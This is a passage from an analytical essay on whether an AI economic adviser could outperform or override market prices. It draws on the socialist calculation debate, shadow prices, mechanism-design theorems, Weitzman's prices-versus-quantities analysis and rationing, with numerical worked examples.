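Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model contains no market prices. It shows who should own a café within a franchise, but not how much flour a country should mill or what the flour should cost. Goldfarb says he has "quibbles" with drawing sweeping conclusions about Hayek, command economies and socialism from the model. If such conclusions were justified, he adds, the possibility of decentralisation would equally suggest that AI might bring a new era of entrepreneurial democratic capitalism.

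His doubt seems right, because a large firm relies heavily on outside prices to plan. Walmart's headquarters decides what its stores stock, but it buys from manufacturers who have other customers and sells to people who can shop elsewhere. If it badly misjudges a product's value, manufacturers refuse its offers or customers don't buy the goods, and the loss appears in its accounts. A state that owned every mine and factory, like the one Mises imagined, would have no outside suppliers or rivals to reveal such mistakes.

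Ontario's liquor shops are closer to planning without prices. A bottle costs the same in every shop, so the warehouse learns of a shortage from a shop's order rather than from a rise in price. The chain can move bottles between warehouses and shops without using prices, but it still relies on wholesale prices, which distributors set, to know what the bottles cost.

Good internal data can therefore give an adviser strong grounds for reallocating a firm's own staff and stock, but not for overriding the market price of flour. That would require knowledge about mills, harvests and other bakers, and most of the businesses with that knowledge have no reason to share it with the firm.

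The economist Heng-fu Zou reaches a similar view in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem* (2025). He accepts that AI strengthens the case for some kinds of planning, such as logistics, but argues that data differ from knowledge, prediction from discovery, and simulated prices from market prices. He concludes that planning works best within a competitive order guided by prices.

The claim about data is the least convincing of these, since Zalando's software could use data to predict in which cases its managers knew more than its algorithm. The claim about simulated prices is stronger, because people with money at stake in a market price have a reason to check whether it is right.

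In a 2023 column for Project Syndicate, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu called "AI socialism", the hope that AI could enable planners to find the best allocation, a superficial critique of Hayek. He thought so partly because Hayek had said that the kind of knowledge he was describing cannot by its nature enter into statistics. Acemoglu inferred that even an all-powerful language model could not deal with such knowledge. That goes too far, because recordings and sensors now capture much that statistics left out.

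Even if AI could do everything the market does, Acemoglu would still worry about the power it gave to a central authority. His example is the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. He says the famine was not a miscalculation, because Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as he could. A more accurate adviser would have made Stalin better at taking it. This is a serious objection to giving one body control of an economy, but it does not show that market prices are accurate, and it is much weaker against a café chain.

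Acemoglu also doubted that markets would keep knowledge decentralised. A few large companies were leading AI development, and he thought a large share of humanity might get its information from the same model. He therefore wanted regulation to protect decentralisation, although Hayek's ideas are usually used to argue against regulation. Goldfarb is more hopeful, provided that several developers keep competing and regulators allow open models.

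### A simulated planner and a simulated market

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares planning with a market across whole artificial economies, each with 150 sectors and 140 firms. In each economy, it tests separately how well a planner and a market meet people's demand. It scores each by adding up eleven kinds of failure, including unmet demand, inequality, pollution and administrative cost. A lower total, called the loss, is better.

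The planner receives an estimate of demand that is off by about 3% on average. It uses a production matrix, a table of how much of each sector's output every other sector needs. Suppose people want 100 tonnes of steel, each tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, and each tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel. Making only 100 tonnes of steel would leave people short, because the coal mines use some of it. Solving for both amounts together gives about 105 tonnes of steel and 53 of coal. The planner does the same for all 150 sectors, within their capacity limits, and puts essential goods first.

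In the market, each firm belongs to one sector and produces more when its expected profit margin is higher. Over ten rounds, prices rise where demand exceeds supply and fall where it doesn't.

The planner easily beat the market, with a mean loss of 0.10 against 0.31 in ten economies. In five more economies set aside for testing, the figures were 0.11 and 0.31. A version of the market with stronger hedging and smoother price changes did slightly better than the original market, at about 0.27. The planner won in every economy and under every tested weighting of the eleven failures.

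Fernández Salguero nevertheless says the result does not show that planning is superior. Only the planner used the production matrix. The simulated firms did not buy inputs from one another, so the market was not coordinating the same production process. Many sectors also had no firms, because the program assigned 140 firms to 150 sectors at random. Chance alone should leave about 59 sectors empty, and in a representative economy 61 sectors (about 41%) were empty. Firms could not enter an empty sector however high its price rose, whereas the planner set a production target for every sector.

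Other design choices also helped the planner. The program fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero, so the planner could never lose points for them. The planner had a rule for meeting essential needs, but the market had no equivalent, such as emergency reserves or public purchasing. In a simulated fuel crisis, 78% of essential demand went unmet in the market and only 8% under the planner. This result is a good argument for some rule about essentials, but a market economy could have one too.

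Four of the five kinds of economy in the final test had also appeared in the first ten, so the test was mostly a repeat with new random numbers. Fernández Salguero later ran another hundred economies, and the planner won in all of them. But more runs of the same program could not correct the imbalance, because every run used the same rules.

The simulation supports Lange's remark about electronic computers. A separate test solved the production equations for 2,600 sectors in less than a hundredth of a second. The simulation is much less informative about local knowledge. The program gives the planner the true production matrix, the capacity of every sector and a slightly noisy average of the hidden local conditions in each region. Because the planner starts with this information, the simulation cannot test Hayek's claim that no planner could obtain it.

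## What do the theorems say about allocating without prices?

When a computer finds the best way to use scarce resources, its solution implies a price for each of them, even if it wasn't asked to calculate prices. Fernández Salguero's simulated planner, which worked out what each sector should make from a table of quantities, therefore only appears to allocate without prices.

### Prices inside a plan

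The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed a method for such problems in the late 1930s, after the laboratory of the Plywood Trust brought one to his institute. *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production* (Kantorovich 1960), the English translation of his 1939 report, describes a workshop that makes an item from two parts. In a day, each of its three milling machines can make 10 of the first part or 20 of the second. Each of its three turret lathes can make 20 or 30, and its one automatic lathe can make 30 or 80. If every machine makes equal numbers of both parts, the workshop finishes 77 items a day. The best plan yields 86, with the turret lathes making only the first part, the automatic lathe making only the second, and the milling machines making some of each.

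That plan implies a price. The milling machines do both jobs, and they give up two second parts for each first part they make, so a first part is worth two second parts. Measured in second parts, a turret lathe's daily output is worth 40 if it makes first parts and 30 if it makes second parts. The automatic lathe's is worth 60 if it makes first parts and 80 if it makes second parts. An operator who knew only this ratio and the speed of her own machine would choose the job she has in the best plan.

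The same thing happens with a scarce input. Suppose a planner has 100 kilograms of metal. A pump takes 2 kilograms and is worth 300 dollars to its users, a valve takes 1 kilogram and is worth 120 dollars, and nobody needs more than 30 pumps. With *x* pumps and *y* valves, the planner's problem is to

maximise 300*x* + 120*y*, subject to 2*x* + *y* ≤ 100 and *x* ≤ 30.

Pumps bring in 150 dollars per kilogram of metal and valves only 120, so the planner makes all 30 pumps and turns the remaining 40 kilograms into 40 valves. The total value is 9,000 + 4,800, or 13,800 dollars.

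An extra kilogram of metal would become a valve worth 120 dollars, so that is the metal's shadow price. The limit on pumps has a shadow price of 60 dollars, because if people needed one more pump, it would add 300 dollars but use the metal for two valves worth 240. At these prices, the 100 kilograms of metal and the 30 pump places are together worth 100 × 120 + 30 × 60 = 13,800 dollars, the same as the output of the best plan. This equality, which mathematicians call duality, holds for every problem of this type that has a best plan. Segal (2006) points out in *Communication in Economic Mechanisms* that some algorithms find the best plan without computing these prices, but anyone can work them out afterwards.

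Shadow prices let a planner delegate. Suppose an engineer proposes a hinge that takes 3 kilograms of metal and would be worth 330 dollars. The metal alone costs 360 dollars at the shadow price, so she can drop the idea without seeing the rest of the plan. In *Award ceremony speech*, which introduced the winners of the 1975 Nobel prize in economics, the economist Ragnar Bentzel said Kantorovich had concluded that lower-level managers could make production decisions this way with no loss of efficiency. But the price alone doesn't always determine how much to make. Valves exactly break even when metal is priced at 120 dollars per kilogram, so a manager who saw only that price would be equally happy to make 10 valves or 40.

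The metal's shadow price is only as accurate as the pump and valve values the planner started with. If the planner wrongly valued a valve at 90 dollars, the shadow price would fall and the hinge would look profitable. The workshop would then turn metal into hinges worth 110 dollars a kilogram when it could have made valves worth 120.

*Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (McAllester, 2026) applies duality to an imagined economy in which machines do all the production and management. The optimisation supplies shadow prices for things consumers never buy, such as engines that go into cars. For the goods they do buy, McAllester uses the prices they pay, which the system has to measure repeatedly as output changes. His fully automated economy therefore still has a consumer market, though he assumes this and does not prove that no other source of data could work.

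Tjalling Koopmans, who shared the prize with Kantorovich, developed similar mathematics in wartime Washington while working out how to route empty ships. He could calculate good routes, but he first needed someone like Hayek's shipper to tell him where the ships were.

### How much do people have to communicate?

Suppose for now that everyone is honest and willing to tell the planner anything. Leonid Hurwicz, and separately Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter in 1974, asked how many numbers somebody must announce to prove that an allocation is efficient, meaning that nobody could be better off without making someone else worse off. In *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, Nisan and Segal (2006) summarise the finding that, in the classical model of an economy, announcing competitive prices proves this with the fewest numbers.

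Suppose Ana has 10 kilograms of rice and 2 of beans, while Ben has 2 of rice and 10 of beans. Someone announces that a kilogram of rice costs 2 kilograms of beans and that Ana will sell Ben 3 kilograms of rice. Those two numbers are enough to specify the trade, since they imply that Ben gives Ana 6 kilograms of beans. Ana and Ben each check whether they would choose to trade that amount at that price.

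If both agree, the allocation is efficient. Anything Ana would like better costs more than she can afford at that price, and the same is true of Ben. Two bundles that they both preferred would therefore cost more than all the rice and beans they own, so there isn't enough food for them.

One number would not be enough. Suppose each person always spends a fixed share of their wealth on rice. The trade above is right if Ana's share is about 64% and Ben's is about 71%. Segal shows that with tastes of this kind, no other pair of shares leads to the same price and trade. The announcement therefore has to distinguish between all possible pairs of shares, which takes two numbers. With *N* people and *L* goods, it takes *N*(*L* − 1). By contrast, a full description of Ana's tastes would take infinitely many numbers, because it would have to cover every combination of rice and beans.

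James Jordan added in 1982 that competitive prices are the only method that achieves this minimum without leaving anyone worse off than if they had not traded. *The Unique Informational Efficiency of the Competitive Mechanism* (2004) establishes the minimum for economies that also produce goods.

Mount and Reiter's result depends on how one measures the size of a message. A person could pack 2.5 and 3.7 into the single number 23.57 by alternating their digits, so the theorem needs a condition that rules out such tricks. Walker showed in *On the informational size of message spaces* that the result is true under some definitions of message size, including the one he found most appealing, and false under others.

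The count also covers only the final announcement, not the search for it, which took Lange's board several tries. Segal notes that such searches are very quick in some settings, but nobody can guarantee this in general.

The theorem explains why prices can coordinate people with so little communication, but it gives an AI adviser a fairly weak reason to defer to them. Sending a million numbers now costs almost nothing, and a planner with a good approximation of Ana's tastes could come close to the best allocation.

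### Finding the right allocation means finding prices

Nisan and Segal proved that any procedure that finds an efficient allocation also reveals prices that support it, meaning prices at which each person would choose what the allocation gives them. The result holds even if everyone is honest and nobody mentions a price. Their model assumes that people can compensate one another with money.

Segal illustrates this with a single object that two people, again Ana and Ben, each value at 0, 1, 2 or 3 dollars. In the shortest procedure, Ana says whether her value is low (0 or 1) or high (2 or 3), and Ben then decides who gets the object. If she says low, he takes it unless his value is 0. If she says high, he takes it only if his value is 3.

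| Ana's message | Ben's decision | What an observer learns | Supporting price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Ana gets it | Ben's value is 0 | 0 |
| Low | Ben gets it | Ana's value is at most 1, Ben's at least 1 | 1 |
| High | Ana gets it | Ana's value is at least 2, Ben's at most 2 | 2 |
| High | Ben gets it | Ben's value is 3 | 3 |

The general reason is much the same. Suppose we can tell from the messages that Ben should get the object. The messages then rule out every case in which Ana values it more, so the most Ana might still value it is no more than the least Ben might. At any price between those two values, Ben would be willing to buy and Ana would be willing to go without.

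An adviser that overrides a market price and gets the allocation right has therefore found other prices that fit that allocation better, whether or not it displays them. But the theorem concerns the prices that would support an efficient allocation. Market prices may be quite different when traders panic, so the theorem is no reason to trust a quoted price.

The supporting prices may also differ from ordinary market prices. Suppose a developer would pay 30,000 dollars for two neighbouring plots of land but nothing for one alone. A farmer would pay 20,000 for either plot and has no use for a second. The developer should get both. To keep the farmer from buying, each plot must cost at least 20,000, but then the pair costs at least 40,000 and the developer won't buy it. No price per plot works, so the pair needs its own price, between 20,000 and 30,000.

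Hurwicz, Mount and Reiter excluded such cases by assuming convexity. Roughly, this means that goods can be divided into any quantity, people like mixtures at least as much as extremes, and production has no economies of scale. Many real allocation problems don't meet these conditions, including any that involve indivisible goods such as factories.

When items can be worth more together than separately, the number of prices grows very fast with the number of items. Thirty different plots have more than a billion possible combinations. Nisan and Segal proved that any procedure guaranteed to find the efficient allocation sometimes requires at least as much communication as reporting one bidder's complete list of values. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help much, because even guaranteeing a better result than selling everything as a single lot requires communication that grows exponentially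 with the number of items.

These results concern guarantees for all possible tastes, and an adviser that already knows something about people's tastes can do much better. If the items are substitutes in a suitable sense, one price per item is enough, and a procedure can find those prices fairly quickly. If the items are identical, like doses of one vaccine, an adviser can get close to the best allocation with very few messages.

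Calculation also becomes harder without convexity. *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova 2026), a paper on why capitalism has lasted, estimates that a very fast supercomputer would need about six days to solve a linear plan with ten billion variables, which Ova considers painful but possible. When the plan has to choose whole factories rather than fractions of them, the problem belongs to a class with no known fast general method. Ova concedes that markets do not solve those problems exactly either, so this difficulty is not a reason to prefer the market's answer to a good approximate plan.

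The theorem about market prices also assumes no externalities. If Ana grows her rice by draining a river where Carl fishes, her agreement with Ben does not show whether Carl is better off.

Prices also cannot show whether an allocation meets some of the goals a planner might have. In Segal's example, a planner wants to give the object to whoever values it most and have the winner pay the loser half of that value, so that both gain equally. If Ben values the object at 60 dollars, he should pay 30, and if he values it at 100, he should pay 50. But he would buy at a price of 30 in either case, so his willingness to buy does not show which payment is right. The planner would have to learn Ben's actual value, which Ben has good reason to understate.

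### What a person gains by misreporting

Suppose a planner wants to give a tonne of metal to the firm that values it most. The metal is worth $130,000 to a magnet maker and $100,000 to a lamp maker. If it is free, both firms will claim it is worth millions.

If the winner has to pay what it reported, each firm will report less than the metal is worth to it. The magnet maker could report 105,000 and keep 25,000 as profit, but it does not know what the lamp maker will report. If it reports 90,000 and the lamp maker reports 95,000, the metal goes to the firm that needs it less.

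*Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (Vickrey, 1961) took up a suggestion the economist Abba Lerner had made in the planning debate, that a state agency might be able to correct imperfect markets. Lerner had not explained how. Vickrey is best known for a payment rule under which the winner pays the highest losing report. Under this rule, the magnet maker pays 100,000 for metal worth 130,000 to it and gains 30,000. It cannot lower its payment by reporting less, and if it reports below 100,000 it loses the metal. If the lamp maker's value were 140,000, the magnet maker could win by exaggerating, but it would pay 140,000, more than the metal is worth to it. Each firm therefore does best by reporting its true value, whatever the other reports.

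A mechanism is a set of rules, like this one, that turns people's messages into an allocation and payments. It is incentive compatible if each participant does best by reporting truthfully. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves later extended Vickrey's idea to many goods and to joint projects. Under the general version, called the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, each person pays the loss that their participation causes everyone else.

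If a second farmer, just like the first, also wants one of the two plots, the farmers should get one each, for a total value of 40,000 dollars. Without the first farmer, the developer would have taken both plots, and the others would have gained 30,000. With him there, the others gain only the second farmer's 20,000, so he pays the difference of 10,000. The second farmer pays the same. The planner collects 20,000 dollars for land that the developer would have bought for 30,000.

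The rule is also open to collusion. Suppose a plot is worth only 10,000 to each farmer, so the developer should win. If both farmers claim a value of 40,000, they win a plot each. Neither farmer then appears to make anyone else worse off, because the other farmer's claimed 40,000 would have beaten the developer's 30,000 on its own, so both pay nothing. One person who wanted both plots could do the same by registering under two names, which is easy online.

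Getting people to report honestly also tends to require more communication. In its basic form, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule requires each person to report a value for every combination of goods, which again means about a billion numbers for 30 plots. Reiter and Reichelstein (1988), in *Game Forms with Minimal Message Spaces*, found that a mechanism that also has to give people the right incentives generally needs larger messages than one that can rely on their honesty.

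### One buyer and one seller

The planner in these examples owned the goods and could sell them cheaply. If the goods belong to someone who also has to agree to the deal, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule runs a deficit. Suppose Erika owns a piano worth 400 dollars to her and 700 to Peter. Under the rule, Peter pays Erika's value of 400, and Erika receives Peter's value of 700. Both have a reason to report their values honestly, but somebody else has to supply the 300-dollar difference.

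Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that no mechanism can make a trade happen exactly when the buyer values the good more than the seller does, if both sides take part voluntarily, nobody provides a subsidy, and each side is honest so long as it expects the other to be. The result holds when the possible values of the buyer and seller overlap and can fall anywhere within their ranges.

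Suppose each of them values the piano at between 0 and 1, in thousands of dollars, with every value equally likely. Peter values it more half the time, by an average of 1/3. The ideal expected gain is therefore 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, or about 167 dollars.

Under the best feasible mechanism, Peter and Erika trade only if his value exceeds hers by at least 1/4. This happens with probability 9/32, and their values then differ by 1/2 on average. The expected gain is therefore 9/64, or about 141 dollars, which is roughly 16% less than the ideal gain.

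Erika and Peter can achieve 9/64 by each naming a price and, if Peter's is higher, trading halfway between the two. Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007), which uses the same piano, explains why they will not name their true values. If Erika asks for slightly more than the piano is worth to her, she loses only the sales on which she would have gained almost nothing, and she gets a better price on the rest. In the equilibrium that yields 9/64, if Erika values the piano at 400 dollars and Peter values it at 600, she asks for about 517 and he offers about 483, so they do not trade and miss a gain of 200 dollars. The same rules also have equilibria with even less trade.

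The limit applies to a planner as much as to a market. By the revelation principle, any set of trading rules has an equivalent mechanism in which people report honestly to a central coordinator, who then does what they would have done for themselves. Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof covers every such coordinator, so it also covers haggling, auctions and an AI mediator that asks both sides what the piano is worth to them.

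A government could escape the limit by using powers that markets lack. It could pay a subsidy, but the smallest that would work in the piano example is 1/6, which equals the expected gain from trade. It could also force people to take part. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already designed a mechanism that is efficient without a subsidy, but some participants expect to lose from it.

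The loss from misreporting shrinks towards zero as a market attracts more buyers and sellers, because each has less influence on the price and less to gain by misreporting. An adviser therefore has more reason to defer to a metal price from a busy exchange than to one from a private deal between a mine and a smelter. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) extends the study of two-party trade to negotiations over several things at once, such as patent portfolios and labour contracts, which rarely have a busy exchange.

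### If an AI could predict people's values

All these limits on incentives arise because the mechanism relies on people to report what only they know. If an AI already knew that the piano was worth 400 dollars to Erika and 600 to Peter, it could suggest a price of 500, and they would trade.

Even a rough prediction would help. If the AI could tell that Erika's value was below 500 and Peter's above 600, both would always accept a fixed price of 550. If it could only place both values between 400 and 600, Erika and Peter would still miss some good trades, but the expected loss would fall from about 26 dollars to about 5. Similarly, an AI that knew which plots a bidder might want to combine would not need to ask about a billion combinations.

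The AI could also use what it learns about one person to check the other. Myerson and Satterthwaite assume that Erika's value reveals nothing about Peter's. A textbook section, *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, cites work by Preston McAfee and Philip Reny showing that the theorem depends on this assumption. Two dealers who follow the same piano market probably have related values, which would make it harder for either to misreport unnoticed.

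But people may change their behaviour once they know that an AI is using it to set prices. Suppose the AI proposes a price halfway between its two predictions, and that Peter's true value is 700 dollars and Erika's is 400. If it predicts both values correctly, Peter pays 550. If he spends a week looking at cheap keyboards online and its estimate of his value drops to 500, he pays 450. His browsing then works like a low bid, and he will do it if saving 100 dollars is worth the trouble to him. If he overdoes it and the estimate falls below 400, the AI will not suggest a trade at all.

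When people can shape their data without giving anything up, predicting their values is just another way of asking for them. The revelation principle then applies, and the best feasible gain is again 9/64. Prediction can beat that limit only if the data are hard to distort. A bakery can easily tell an adviser that it needs more flour, but it would have to waste a lot of electricity to make its ovens look busier than they are. Some bakeries might do so anyway if the extra flour were valuable enough, and a system in which bakeries reported honestly would avoid that waste.

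Ova argues that attaching a cost to reports reinvents the price. This seems too strong, because everyone who gets the flour would have to pay a price for it, while only those who lie bear the cost of running empty ovens.

How much people distort their data will also depend on how the AI uses it. If the planner with the tonne of metal predicted both firms' values and charged the winner the loser's predicted value, the magnet maker would want its own value estimated correctly. It would have a reason to make the lamp maker's value look low, but it has much less control over that firm's data. It also matters whom the AI works for. Segal notes that the more people reveal, the more ways a mechanism's designer has to exploit them. An AI employed by a piano shop could use an accurate estimate of Peter's value to charge him 699 dollars, so Peter might hide his data from it even when an honest exchange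 would help both sides.

Ova also argues that an AI that replaced prices altogether would lose the data it needs. It would learn what people want from records of what they chose when they had to pay, but once prices were abolished, nobody would produce new records and the old ones would gradually go out of date. Ova presents this as an argument, not a theorem, and says that a way of learning people's preferences without a binding budget would refute it. The argument has little force against an adviser that works alongside a market, since people there still buy things. A planner without a market could give everyone a fixed number of points to spend, but people would then be paying prices in points.

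## When does economic theory itself recommend overriding a price?

A price can be an exact measure of what buyers will pay and still be a poor guide to how much of a good people should make, or who should get it. Economic theory gives two main reasons. A trade may have externalities, such as pollution, and a dollar may matter far more to some of the people trading than to others. The traders have made no mistake in either case, so an adviser could not solve the problem by forecasting the price better. (A price that sellers have distorted, for example by all using the same pricing software, is a different problem.)

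An adviser with one of these reasons can recommend adjusting the price or replacing it. A tax or subsidy adjusts the price, and people still respond to it. An order or a ration replaces the price by fixing how much people make or receive, whatever the price is.

### Charging for the harm

Suppose mines that poison a river produce 60 tonnes of metal a day and sell it for $100 a kilogram. Each extra tonne a day lowers what buyers will pay for another kilogram by $1 and raises the cost of producing one by $1. Each kilogram also does $20 of harm to people downstream.

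At 60 tonnes, the last kilogram is worth 100 dollars to its buyer but costs 120 once the harm is included. The best output is 50 tonnes, where the last kilogram is worth 110 dollars and costs the same amount, 90 to produce and 20 in harm. A tax of 20 dollars a kilogram, known as a Pigovian tax, reduces output to that level. Buyers pay 110 dollars, the mines keep 90, and no official has to decide which buyers should go without. The ten tonnes no longer produced had cost an average of 10 dollars a kilogram more than they were worth, so the tax saves 100,000 dollars a day.

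An order limiting the mines to 50 tonnes would at first have the same effect as the tax. But suppose a new use for the metal makes buyers willing to pay 20 dollars more per kilogram. Under the tax, output rises to 60 tonnes and the price to 120 dollars. Under the order, output stays at 50 tonnes and the price rises to 130 dollars, although producing another kilogram would cost only 110, including the harm. The order then wastes 100,000 dollars a day until someone revises it.

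Setting the tax well requires knowing the harm, which the metal price does not show. The mines have a reason to understate it, and the people downstream have a reason to exaggerate it. But the adviser's estimate can be rough. In this example, where the true harm is 20 dollars, a tax of 10 dollars would still recover three-quarters of the loss, and any tax below 40 dollars would be better than none. A tax of 60 dollars would cause four times as much loss as leaving the price alone.

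A tax on the poison would be better than a tax on the metal, because a mine could then lower its tax bill by fitting a filter. But someone would have to measure the poison. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) gives open-pit mines as a case where this is close to impossible, because the pollution seeps through the ground. Checking that a mine has installed the required equipment is much easier.

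### When a fixed quantity is safer

Weitzman compares setting a price with ordering a quantity when the regulator is unsure what compliance will cost firms. If the regulator knew everything, the two would give the same result. He thought economists' general preference for prices had little basis, since a planner needs the same information to choose the right price as to choose the right quantity.

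Suppose a regulator can either charge a mine for each tonne of waste it fails to filter out or order it to remove a fixed amount. At the planned amount, the regulator expects removing the last tonne to cost $10,000 and to be worth $10,000 to people downstream. Each further tonne costs $2,000 more to remove than the one before and is worth $1,000 less. The regulator's cost estimate is off by $2,000 and is equally likely to be too high or too low.

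If the cost turns out 2,000 dollars higher, a mine facing a charge of 10,000 dollars a tonne will remove one tonne less than planned. Ideally, it would remove only two-thirds of a tonne less. The charge therefore leaves removal a third of a tonne below the ideal amount, while the order, which holds the mine to the planned amount, leaves it two-thirds of a tonne above. If the cost turns out lower by the same amount, the errors are the same size in the opposite direction.

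To get the general formula, let *e* be the error in the cost estimate, *C''* the rate at which the cost of another tonne rises, and *B''* the rate at which its value changes, which is negative. Under a charge, the mine changes the amount it removes by −*e*/*C''*. Compared with the order, this gains *e*²/(2*C''*), because the mine cleans less when cleaning is expensive and more when it is cheap. But the value of another tonne also changes with the amount removed, which adds the negative term *B''e*²/(2*C''*²). If *s*² is the average of *e*², the expected advantage of the charge over the order is

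*s*²(*B''* + *C''*) / (2*C''*²).

In thousands of dollars, *s*² is 4, *C''* is 2 and *B''* is −1, so the charge is better by 4 × 1/8 = 0.5, or 500 dollars. If the value of removing another tonne fell by 3,000 dollars with each tonne removed, instead of 1,000, *B''* would be −3 and the result would be −0.5, making the order better by 500 dollars. This could happen if the planned amount makes the river just clean enough for swimming, because removing a little less would lose a lot of value and removing more would add little.

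Suppose an AI adviser halves the typical error in the cost estimate, which cuts *s*² from 4 to 1. The charge's advantage in the first case and the order's advantage in the second both fall to 125 dollars. Better cost estimates make the choice matter less but do not change which option is better, because that depends only on whether *B''* + *C''* is positive.

Other kinds of knowledge can change the answer. Weitzman shows that uncertainty about how strongly firms react to a charge favours the order, so an adviser that reduced this uncertainty could make the charge the better choice. Errors about the benefits normally hurt both options equally, but they affect the choice if they tend to occur with errors about costs. For example, a heatwave might make filtering more expensive and also make a clean river more valuable by bringing more swimmers. If the river's value were 500 dollars a tonne above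 its estimate whenever the cost was 2,000 above its own, and 500 below whenever the cost was 2,000 below, the charge's advantage in the first case would disappear.

How quickly a planner can revise its instructions could matter more than how accurate they are. Weitzman notes that the choice between setting a price and ordering a quantity would be irrelevant if planners could revise their instructions continually and firms responded at once. An AI adviser that updated a mine's production order every hour would come closer to this, but it would need to know the mine's actual costs, which the operator might not report honestly.

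Weitzman's clearest case for ordering a quantity instead of setting a price is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Setting a price would get flights from the cheapest providers, but it might not get enough of them. He makes a similar argument about specialised ball bearings, since a shortage can idle a whole chain of factories while a surplus can be stored. He also observes that companies almost never use prices to allocate things internally. Ford and GM tried internal prices on a limited scale, then returned to ordinary planning.

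Having many producers favours the charge. Suppose two mines, each half the size of the original, have unrelated cost errors. In the case where the order was better by 500 dollars, the charge is now better by 250, because the errors partly cancel and the mine with the cheaper filter does more of the cleaning without anyone having to identify it.

A regulator can also issue a fixed total of permits and let firms trade them, so that the mine with lower cleanup costs cuts more of the pollution. This works less well if the two mines are on different rivers, because one river could end up with most of the poison. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* extends Weitzman's model to permits and finds that when the benefits of cutting pollution at each mine are independent, as they are here, tradable permits are never the most efficient of the three options.

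Weitzman's paper also considers politics, which his formula omits. He suggests that if an executive agency sets the charge while the legislature sets quantities, the charge will be more flexible, but the agency may be more likely to give in to special interests. A computed charge would face the same pressure, because a mining company that cannot dispute the formula can still dispute the estimate of harm used in it.

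### Need and the ability to pay

The other reason to override a price is inequality. In Stanford GSB's *What if markets maximized both efficiency and fairness*, Stanford economist Mohammad Akbarpour objects to economists jumping from the claim that markets maximise surplus to the claim that they maximise welfare. Surplus is the dollar amount by which buyers' values exceed sellers' costs. It equals welfare only if 100 dollars means as much to Bill Gates as to a family facing eviction.

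Weitzman (1977), in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective*, asks whether a market price or equal rations better match a scarce good to people's needs. Suppose there are 24 cans of heating oil for four households, two rich and two poor, and one household in each pair lives in a draughty house. A household's need is the amount it would buy if everyone had the same income.

| Household | Need | Purchase at the market price | Equal ration |
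|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, draughty house | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| Rich, snug house | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Poor, draughty house | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Poor, snug house | 5 | 3 | 6 |

The market leaves each household two cans away from what it needs, and the ration leaves it one can away, so rationing is better here. But if the draughty houses needed nine cans and the snug ones three, the market would still be off by two cans and the ration would be off by three. The case for rationing therefore gets stronger as incomes differ more and weaker as needs differ more.

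Weitzman turns this into a test that uses only purchases and incomes. The price is better when income accounts for less than half of the variation in what people buy, meaning that the variance of purchases among people with the same income is more than half the variance among everyone. In the table these variances are 1 and 5, so rationing is better. With the larger differences in need they are 9 and 13, so the price is better. An AI adviser with reliable sales and income records could run this test for each good, which seems a better use of those records than guessing each household's need.

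The test has serious limits. It measures need by comparing a household's purchases with those of others on the same income, so a family that buys little oil because it is paying off debts appears to need little. It also assumes that need is unrelated to income and that the supply is fixed. If a higher price would bring in more oil, rationing loses that extra supply. Weitzman warned that what happens to the money from sales might be the most important consideration. If the seller were a government that shared the money equally, poor households could buy more oil.

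An equal ration also differs from a price cap, which is often the subject of disputes over emergency pricing. If a cap halved the price in this example, households would want an average of eight cans each, but there would still be only six per household. The cap would create a shortage without determining which households get less than they want.

Letting people sell their rations brings back part of the price system. According to the standard argument, as Weitzman reports it, resale makes everyone better off, though the oil may not go to those who need it most. *Queues, Rations and Market* agrees that resellable rations are best for the poor, followed by non-resellable rations, queues and then no intervention, but it argues that resale can leave some people worse off.

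Giving people equal budgets of points does not remove the need for information either. In the theoretical model in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026), equal points maximize total welfare only if everyone cares equally about the good. If Ana cares twice as much about heating as Ben, she should get twice as many points, so the planner has to know how much each cares.

How much this matters depends on the good. Interfluidity's *Price rationing* (2023) points out that letting only the wealthy afford designer handbags does little harm, but that unequal access to food, water or housing can do tremendous harm when these are not clearly abundant. The post also calls the case for prices very strong where most industries are competitive, because extra demand then mainly increases output and raises prices only modestly.

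### A price floor or two prices

*Redistribution Through Markets* (Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour, 2021) examines what a planner should do if it controls only one market and cares about inequality among the people in it. The planner knows how people's valuations of the good and of money are distributed, but not what any individual's valuations are. It must balance its budget and cannot force anyone to trade.

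Dworczak and colleagues' 2018 draft has a simple example in which the sellers are poorer than the buyers. There are as many buyers as sellers, and the most each buyer would pay is spread evenly across buyers, here from 0 to 100 dollars. Suppose a dollar matters four times as much to a seller as to a buyer. The table compares the market price with the best price floor and with the best pair of separate prices for buyers and sellers. With separate prices, the planner collects the difference and divides it equally among all sellers.

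| | Market price | Price floor | Two prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays | $20 | $25 | $50 |
| Seller receives for the good | $20 | $25 | $12.50 |
| Payment to every seller | none | none | $18.75 |
| Share of sellers who sell | 80% | 75% | 50% |
| Gain per buyer and seller, in plain dollars | $40 | $37.50 | $34.38 |
| Gain if a seller's dollar counts four times | $64 | $65.63 | $100 |

The price floor barely helps. Every seller wants to sell at that price but only three-quarters can, and some who sell value the good more than some who miss out. Charging buyers more than sellers receive reduces trade further, but the payment it finances is worth far more to the sellers. In this example, using two prices is much better than imposing a floor. If a dollar mattered at most three times as much to sellers as to buyers, the best single price would be the market price.

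However, sellers receive the payment whether or not they sell. If people could become sellers just to collect it, the scheme might run out of money. Dworczak and colleagues find that if such payments are impossible, the price floor is the best option in this example.

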